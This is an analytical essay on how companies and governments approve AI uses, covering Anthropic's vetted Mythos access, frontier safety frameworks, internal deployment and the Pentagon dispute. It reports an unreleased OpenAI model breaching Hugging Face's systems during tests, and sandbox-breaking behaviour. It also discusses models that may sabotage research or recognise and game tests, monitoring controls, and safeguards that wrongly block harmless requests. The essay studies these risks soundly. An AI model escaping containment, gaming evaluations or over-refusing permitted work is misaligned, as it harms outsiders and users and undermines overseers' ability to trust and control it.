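In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store data from phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had so far found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the cloud storage and AI services involved but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

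The standard terms worked as a category approval because they let customers store any data for any purpose they did not forbid. Microsoft could not monitor use as OpenAI did, because it had promised not to look at its customers' content. Its investigators examined only the company's own records, such as accounts and emails. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

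An individual review at the start might have helped if someone had asked where the data came from. But the unit could have given a vague answer, and the use could have changed after the review. A supplier that cannot inspect content could watch for other signs, such as a sudden rise in storage, though many lawful projects would show the same signs.

The withdrawal may also have come too late to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to an extract from the Guardian's report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. A customer that can switch to a competitor may continue a prohibited use after its supplier withdraws.

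### Why individual approval returned

A request to check whether a software flaw is exploitable can look the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from someone planning to attack the hospital. Monitoring the text is a poor way to tell them apart, so it helps to know who is asking. Telling them apart became more urgent as AI models got better at finding and exploiting such flaws.

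Anthropic chose the first users of its Claude Mythos Preview model individually. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. In June the company added about 150 more, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

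By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so limited access still brought large benefits. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools. Admitting 100,000 of them at a rate of 150 every two months would take more than a century.

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement. In April it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the practitioner newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). In August it divided its Daybreak programme for approved defenders into two tiers, according to its changelog. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and offers models trained specifically for security, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which customers can use to test whether an attack would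 succeed. OpenAI says both tiers are for explicitly authorised work.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos allow a more direct comparison of the two approaches. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to applicants Anthropic has vetted.

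Anthropic approves uses of Fable by category and automatically checks every request. When the safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests.

Anthropic first split the model this way on 9 June 2026. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It said a major challenge was making them both strong and precise. The launch version gave up some precision. Anthropic admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

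Even a low rate of interruptions can mean many mistakes when misuse is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves serious misuse and the safeguards interrupt 500 of the 10,000. Even if they catch the harmful session, the other 499 interruptions are errors.

Anthropic has since made the safeguards more selective. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone do harm. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before, which is plausible if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes. To confirm this, an outsider would need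 to know how many harmful requests each version lets through.

The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted areas. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. Anthropic published cybersecurity test scores for Mythos but not for Fable, so it is unclear how much the safeguards reduce performance for security researchers without approval.

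### How Anthropic vets applicants

Security professionals apply through a programme that Anthropic expanded in October 2026, and biologists have a separate one. The table summarises the three levels of access in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised trial attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised trial attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
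| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Every applicant must prove their identity and describe their security work. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. OpenAI's form for GPT-3 apps also asked for a LinkedIn profile, but OpenAI's reviewers judged the app more than the person.

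Anthropic relies on applicants' word for some requirements. Organisations attest that they have the required security controls, such as replacing access keys every seven days. In-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each trial attack in advance. In effect, Anthropic approves the team and leaves approval of individual uses to that person.

Approving a customer also means approving a category in another way, because the programme covers new models as Anthropic releases them. A team that joined in October to use Mythos 5.1 could use the more capable Mythos 5.2 in November. It could then do more damage than when Anthropic assessed it, even if the team itself had not changed.

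After admitting customers, Anthropic by default stores their data and has people review requests that its automated systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. Some customers are exempt from data storage and can keep that exemption for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong. The company is developing a system that would run automated checks on data that customers store themselves. Such a system might have helped Microsoft in the Israeli case, though a military customer might not have accepted it.

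A customer that wants to use its access to Anthropic's model in a service for others must apply again for each product. Anthropic accepts services in which the customer's own staff operate the model, and defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let users write their own prompts. OpenAI's reviewers drew a similar line between constrained and open-ended apps in 2020.

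Anthropic has also widened access by limiting the product instead of vetting each user. In August it began running Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws, on Mythos 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that the product was in public beta for enterprise customers.

### What companies do not count in public

Anthropic says that applicants who fail can try again after seven days, and that those who ask for too much access can receive a lower level. It doesn't give the number of refusals or withdrawals. AppSec Santa gives a first-hand account of being blocked by Claude one morning and approved that afternoon. This single case is evidence that approval can be quick, but not that Anthropic can tell honest applicants from dishonest ones.

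Companies have understandable reasons for publishing little. Detailed accounts of refusals would help dishonest applicants write better applications, and accounts of misuse could expose customers or unfixed flaws. Totals would reveal much less of this sensitive information. A company could publish how many people applied, how many it refused, how many succeeded on a second attempt and how many later lost access. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a low number of known incidents reflects good vetting or poor detection.

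Even with these totals, comparing misuse of Fable and Mythos would be difficult. Applicants for Mythos are mostly security professionals, while almost anyone can use Fable. Anthropic might also detect more misuse among Mythos customers simply because it watches them more closely. A better test would compare similar security teams, some using Mythos and others using Fable, and record both the misuse and the legitimate work that each arrangement blocked.

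## How AI companies clear their own models for release and internal use

Before a company can vet customers for a new model, it has to decide that the model is safe enough to offer. Its own staff may already be using the model by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework for making these decisions about frontier models (the most capable ones). Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

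The frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a model can pass every check and still write poor discharge summaries.

Companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws in California, New York and the EU now draw on them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit California and EU law. It kept its older framework for managing the most serious risks, including the rules that go further than the law. A disputed OpenAI release can therefore raise the question of whether the company broke its own rules, as well as whether it broke the law.

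### What prompts a full review

All three frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. The threshold defines a category, and Anthropic's staff decide which models belong in it.

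OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and sets two levels in each. At the High level, a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at the Critical level it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI assesses every new frontier model it plans to release, but it assesses an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to publish its findings with each new model.

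The main trigger for review at Google DeepMind is a model reaching a "critical capability level". Staff then write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February that a "corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release. Google (2026) says its Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on those models also go through launch reviews.

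From October 2024, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Its current policy instead requires a separate public analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic covers other new models in its next periodic report.

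| Company | What prompts a full assessment | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months have passed, or a model is significantly more capable | All public models and some internal ones, or the one new model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or an update with an unexpected jump in capability | That model | Company leadership |
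| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | That model | An internal governance body |

A numerical trigger is easier to check, but a model can become much more dangerous without crossing it, for instance if it gets better tools. A trigger based on judgment can take such changes into account, but it is a form of self-classification, because the company that wants to release the model decides whether the improvement is significant.

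Small improvements between models could add up under Anthropic's rule. With new models, the company publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, and an analysis in a system card counts as public. If each model is only slightly better than the last, each card can reset the comparison, so no model ever needs a separate analysis. Predicate creep among medical devices works in much the same way, but under Anthropic's rule the next periodic report should limit the buildup to about six months of changes.

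None of the three frameworks requires outside approval, although governments now review some models before release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), says the update improved the framework overall, but calls its new section on governance "thin" and still reliant on internal judgment. The other two companies also rely largely on internal judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision, and the board usually learns of it afterward.

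### One report for many models

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its unit of approval from a single model to all the models it has released to the public. Anthropic (2026) had promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February. On 24 February it introduced Risk Reports, each of which covers all its publicly released models.

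A Risk Report also covers an internal model if Anthropic decides it could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and similar models can share one analysis. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, they also decide whether plans to develop and deploy models can go ahead.

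Reviewing many models together can reveal problems that aren't specific to any one of them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it first rated the risk of chemical and biological misuse, and it raised that rating retroactively. In its review, the company had relied on the filters without establishing that they were fully working. A review of one new model could easily repeat that mistake by treating the filters as already approved.

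Periodic reports also give reviewers more time. Anthropic's first framework required an assessment every three months, and the company found that this pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. In the break-even model described earlier, overloaded reviewers catch fewer problems per case. A report on its own schedule may also be easier to write candidly than one a product team needs for an imminent launch.

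The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld. His approval depends on the company not leaving out the worst of it. Readers of the redacted public version cannot easily check this, though Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and shares the full text with at least 200 employees.

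The main disadvantage is that new models come out faster than the reports on them and the reviews of those reports. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report and published its findings on 8 May (METR, 2026). The findings applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by then Anthropic had given selected organisations the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. METR noted that neither the report nor its review covered that model.

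The next review cycle was also slow. Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and METR's review of its section on automated research appeared on 5 November. The review assessed the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. By the time it appeared, Anthropic's customers were using Mythos 5.1. An outside review that arrives this late can improve only later decisions.

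Anthropic's policy allows an external review to finish after the board has considered the report, though the company says it will try to avoid this. Reviewers can receive a report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. The policy requires an external review only if the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request one.

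The February rewrite changed the standard as well as the unit. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

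In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow. Both can be right, because employees or customers who chose Anthropic because of the old promise lost something, but a promise the company expected to break would have protected nobody.

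In a related change in April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Experts disagreed about the new framework, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

A company can justify any single release by comparing its model with rivals' models, even as the total danger grows. If five companies offer similar models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would make little difference. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, and the report must describe how Anthropic's models compare with competitors' and what the company has done to encourage regulation.

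### When the supplier replaces the model

An update that a company considers minor can still matter to its customers. Companies use the frameworks to assess whether a new version could help someone build a weapon or could itself escape control. A hospital wants to know whether the new version still records a patient's allergies, and an update could change that without coming near any of the frameworks' thresholds.

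Customers may not know when a supplier replaces a model. Software can request a fixed version or use a general name such as "chat-latest", which the supplier regularly reassigns to a new model. Suppose a hospital tests a summariser built on "chat-latest" in March and approves it for one ward. If the supplier reassigns the name in May, the ward would be using a model that the supplier has approved but the hospital has not. The software's name, contract and screen can all stay the same, so nothing prompts the hospital's committee to meet again.

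This is drift after approval, and it can affect every customer on the same day. It also makes incidents harder to investigate. If a doctor finds an error in June, the hospital may be unable to repeat the request with the model that made the error. The change is even harder to notice in a product built on another company's model, because the hospital deals with the product's vendor and may not know which model name the vendor uses.

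The simplest protection is to approve a fixed version and require the vendor to announce any change of version. The hospital then misses improvements and still has to retest when the supplier retires the old version, but it knows when to retest. A vendor that insists on approval under a general name instead of a fixed version could commit to a test that each new model must pass before its customers receive it, like the plans for future changes that the FDA approves in advance.

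A hospital can also look for changes itself by regularly checking a sample of summaries. If 5% of summaries had serious errors when the hospital approved the tool, a sample of 200 would contain about ten. The hospital would probably notice if the rate rose to 10%, which would double the count to 20. But a rise to 6% would add only two, and the count often varies by about three by chance. This check would therefore miss small changes, which could still affect many patients across a health service.

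### Use inside the company

A release gate protects the public from a model the company has not yet offered, but it protects no one from what the model does inside the company. There, under fewer restrictions than a customer would face, the model may write code, run experiments and help train other models.

Internal use is a particular concern because, according to Anthropic's policy, a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could do the most damage at an AI company. It could influence how the company trains the next model or change the evidence staff use to judge whether that model is safe. Wrongly clearing a model for internal use could therefore also weaken the company's checks before release.

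In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also determined that Astra, another system unreleased at the time, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The breach happened during internal tests of hacking ability, so an approval check before release, or even before wider use by staff, would have come too late. The immediate failure was poor containment, which let the model reach outside systems. But the test also needed its own approval. It was a deployment that could harm outsiders, so someone needed to approve its network access and permissions as carefully as a product's.

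OpenAI responded by tightening both across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind had already said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2025). "Large-scale" leaves room for judgment. A pilot could grow from one team using a new model for an afternoon, which probably doesn't qualify, to a thousand automated researchers, which probably do, without anyone making a new decision.

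Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. Once staff are using a model, Anthropic relies on several controls:

- sandboxes, which limit what the model can reach
- classifiers that can block an action before it happens
- reviews of proposed changes to code
- automated monitoring that looks for problems in records of the model's work

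The first three measures can prevent some harmful acts. The monitoring often detects them only afterwards, which is soon enough for a mistake that staff can reverse but too late for a stolen model.

The August report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. An AI reviewer might well find errors that tired people miss, but there are two reasons to give its approval little weight. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept mistakes they share with other models, and a model with hidden goals would have a motive to approve.

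The public learns about internal models later than about released ones. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Because the period starts with that determination, staff may already have been using the model for some time. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must then discuss whether any such decision still seems reasonable. This is more than most organisations in the earlier sections do after approving a system, but Anthropic is reviewing its own decisions.

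In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for legislation that would set stricter rules for frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and the government could block either step. Each model would again need its own approval, whereas Anthropic's own policy lets a periodic report cover many models.

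### A disputed threshold for AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company that crosses it could develop much more dangerous models before anyone had worked out how to control them. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is about to, and automation is a plausible cause.

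Doubling the rate of progress is a stricter test than doubling researchers' output, because doubling the work does not always double the results. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version made clear that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic set the threshold this way because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and steady progress might continue without accelerating. However, Anthropic was close to the threshold when it changed the definition, and it was also responsible for measuring how close it was.

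In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said a true factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

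METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public wording therefore understated how close Anthropic was to that threshold, although METR did not conclude that the company had approved a dangerous model.

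The main problems seem to be the category itself and how Anthropic reported the result. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so a rule that depends on the difference will often give an arbitrary answer. Anthropic could not have removed that uncertainty, but it could have told the public what it told METR. A range, such as 1.7 to 2.2, would have shown readers that the threshold might already have been crossed.

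A model that crosses the threshold is classified as "highly capable", and it must then have an external review if the report leaves out important information. Anthropic also promises that if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop one, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

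For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had more information than most outside reviewers, because Anthropic gave it the private report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations had seen that evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it.

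Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning. The arrangement is still stronger than the one for another part of the same report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer who knows a veto is possible might still soften a criticism before anyone asks, though nothing suggests that happened here.

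Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted material, went further than her colleagues and argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. At the time, the company's filing for its planned share sale said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy treats both grounds alike, so the amendment settled the classification but left open whether the August report was wrong.

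### A wait before models help build their successors

Measuring acceleration is difficult, so it may be easier to limit how soon a company can use a new model for research. Amodei proposed in November that the law require a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

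The wait would be a condition on a category, because it would apply to every model that fits the description without an official first having to prove that a particular model is dangerous. It would also be narrower than a pause because, as Amodei words it, the company could use the model for other work, such as finding software flaws or testing safeguards.

Anthropic has started a shorter version as an experiment, in which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security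 measures can keep up.

These two measures protect against different risks. Pausing general release keeps a model from the public but lets staff use it, while the waiting period restricts one kind of use by staff. If the release pause lasted much longer than 14 days, Anthropic could spend months building new models with systems that outsiders could not test, unless evaluators inside the company had access. Amodei says such evaluators have begun working there.

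Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are midpoints of very wide ranges, and the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown.

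Lifland supports the proposal but would make the wait longer. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, is more critical of it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considers 14 days plainly inadequate. He imagines that only six more generations of models separate the start of runaway progress from the outcome he fears, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei responds to calls for a pause by arguing that one would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

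Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume it applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could avoid the wait by giving its staff five modest updates instead of one large one. A regulator could prevent this kind of splitting, described earlier, by comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait.

It is also unclear which work is forbidden. Amodei describes AI-written code for filtering data as one of the mundane methods AI companies have used for years to build models. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in that code might be doing routine maintenance, improving the next model's training, or, often, both. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all important development work and use AI to check them. These checks might reveal violations, but only if someone has first defined what a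 violation is.

A 90-day wait makes a model safer only if people use it to test the model, watch how it behaves in permitted work and fix what they find, and if they can extend the wait when they find something bad. A company that spent the 90 days preparing experiments to start on day 91 would lose some speed without learning much about the risk.

### Models that recognise a test

Each of these gates depends partly on tests of how a model behaves, and a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot guarantee it will always meet its recommended standard on misalignment, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its August report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

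Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company estimates a 5% chance that its new model would sabotage research. A harmless model always passes the company's test, and a harmful one passes 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. If a harmful model would never recognise the test, a pass lowers the estimate to about 1%. If it would recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever it did, it would pass 60% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 3%. If it would always recognise the test and behave well, a pass leaves the estimate at 5%.

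A model that mentions the possibility of a test may be harmless and might act the same way regardless. A reviewer cannot distinguish it from a model that is hiding something, because both could notice the same clues. Repeating the test at a second approval stage does not help much, because the model may recognise it there for the same reasons.

More realistic tests would help, and so would examining what happens inside the model as well as its answers. Anthropic says its assessments include such methods. Records of ordinary work are also useful, since a model is less likely to treat a routine request as a test. But a company can collect those records only after letting its staff use the model, so it has to approve the first internal deployment on weaker evidence than later ones. It can limit the damage from a mistake at that point by starting with few users, little access and tasks that people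 can undo.

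## What happened when governments were the customer or the approver

In 2026 the US government pushed for both kinds of approval. The Pentagon, as a customer, wanted AI companies to permit every lawful use of their models in advance. The same administration, in overseeing new models, moved towards deciding which customers could use them.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), issued a strategy memo on military AI. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), suppliers would in effect have to drop any restriction that went further than the law.

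A supplier that agrees in advance to let the military use its AI for anything the law allows could hardly give a broader category approval. The military usually decides for itself whether a particular use is lawful.

Anthropic had already approved a wide range of military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses the company allowed. In negotiations that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

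Anthropic objected to the use of its model, Claude, in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough. A better model with good test results might resolve that objection, but no test could resolve Anthropic's objection to surveillance, where it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

Anthropic wanted to exclude two categories of use and permit everything else without a request. A senior official told Axios that the two categories had a lot of grey area and that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic would be unworkable (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The second point is a strong objection to individual approval, since a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic wasn't asking to approve individual uses. Its chief executive,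 Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

The Pentagon's complaint had some basis. Emil Michael, its chief negotiator, accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. The offer made the ban more flexible, but it also meant that a company executive would give or refuse permission over the phone in an emergency.

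### Who decides at the edge of a category

Someone still has to decide what an excluded category covers. Suppose an analyst wants Claude to search purchased phone-location records for a foreign agent's contacts, and the records include thousands of Americans. The analyst might call this foreign intelligence, while a privacy lawyer might call it mass surveillance. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* gives the example of a weapons system that could destroy a dangerous drone swarm almost instantly, but with a small chance of also firing on a civilian flight.

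The Pentagon held that the military should make such decisions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, said a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Elected leaders, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. However, voters can judge only the uses they hear about, and many uses would be classified.

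The government also worried that the exclusions would grow. At a hearing in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A contract that fixed the two exclusions for its full term would have addressed part of that concern. What counts as lawful can also change, because Congress can amend the law and government lawyers can reinterpret it.

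Anthropic had little power to enforce its exclusions. It could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, so the limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon therefore already decided first in every doubtful case, and Anthropic could object only if it found out about the use.

One such discovery may have worsened the dispute. The official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a contractor that supplies Claude to the military, whether the model had been used in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing them with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael cited the episode as a reason to doubt that the company would keep its software running.

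### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced that he was excluding Anthropic. The agreement permits any lawful use and ties the sensitive cases to existing laws and Pentagon policies. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced changes on 2 March, with new wording that prohibits the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

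| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted by default | Everything outside two excluded categories | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded | Limited by existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Doubtful cases | Anthropic could enforce its own reading | The government's reading applies |
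| Technical control after deployment | None | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and monitoring |

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, thinks the main difference is who interprets the limits. If the government decides that a use is lawful, OpenAI can dispute it only afterwards, and a ruling might take months or years. She also worries that the word "intentionally" would let an analyst who gathered information about Americans as a by-product of another task say that surveillance was never the purpose. Anthropic's wording had a similar weakness, since people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance.

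OpenAI may still have more practical control than Anthropic had, because a filter can stop a request immediately. But it is unclear what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. In his memo, Hegseth tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could cover filters as well as contract terms.

OpenAI also kept one form of individual approval. It said that defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. This rule is easier to operate than a review of each use, because everyone knows which agency is asking.

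The gap between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been small by the end. On 4 March, after the government had announced its punishment of Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*.

### From two excluded uses to an excluded company

The Pentagon could have simply stopped buying Claude. Instead, on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

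A disagreement about two kinds of use had become a ban on all uses, and the ban's scope was unclear. Contractors' trade associations complained that they had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. For example, it was hard to know whether the military could still buy a logistics program if an engineer had used Claude to write ten lines of it.

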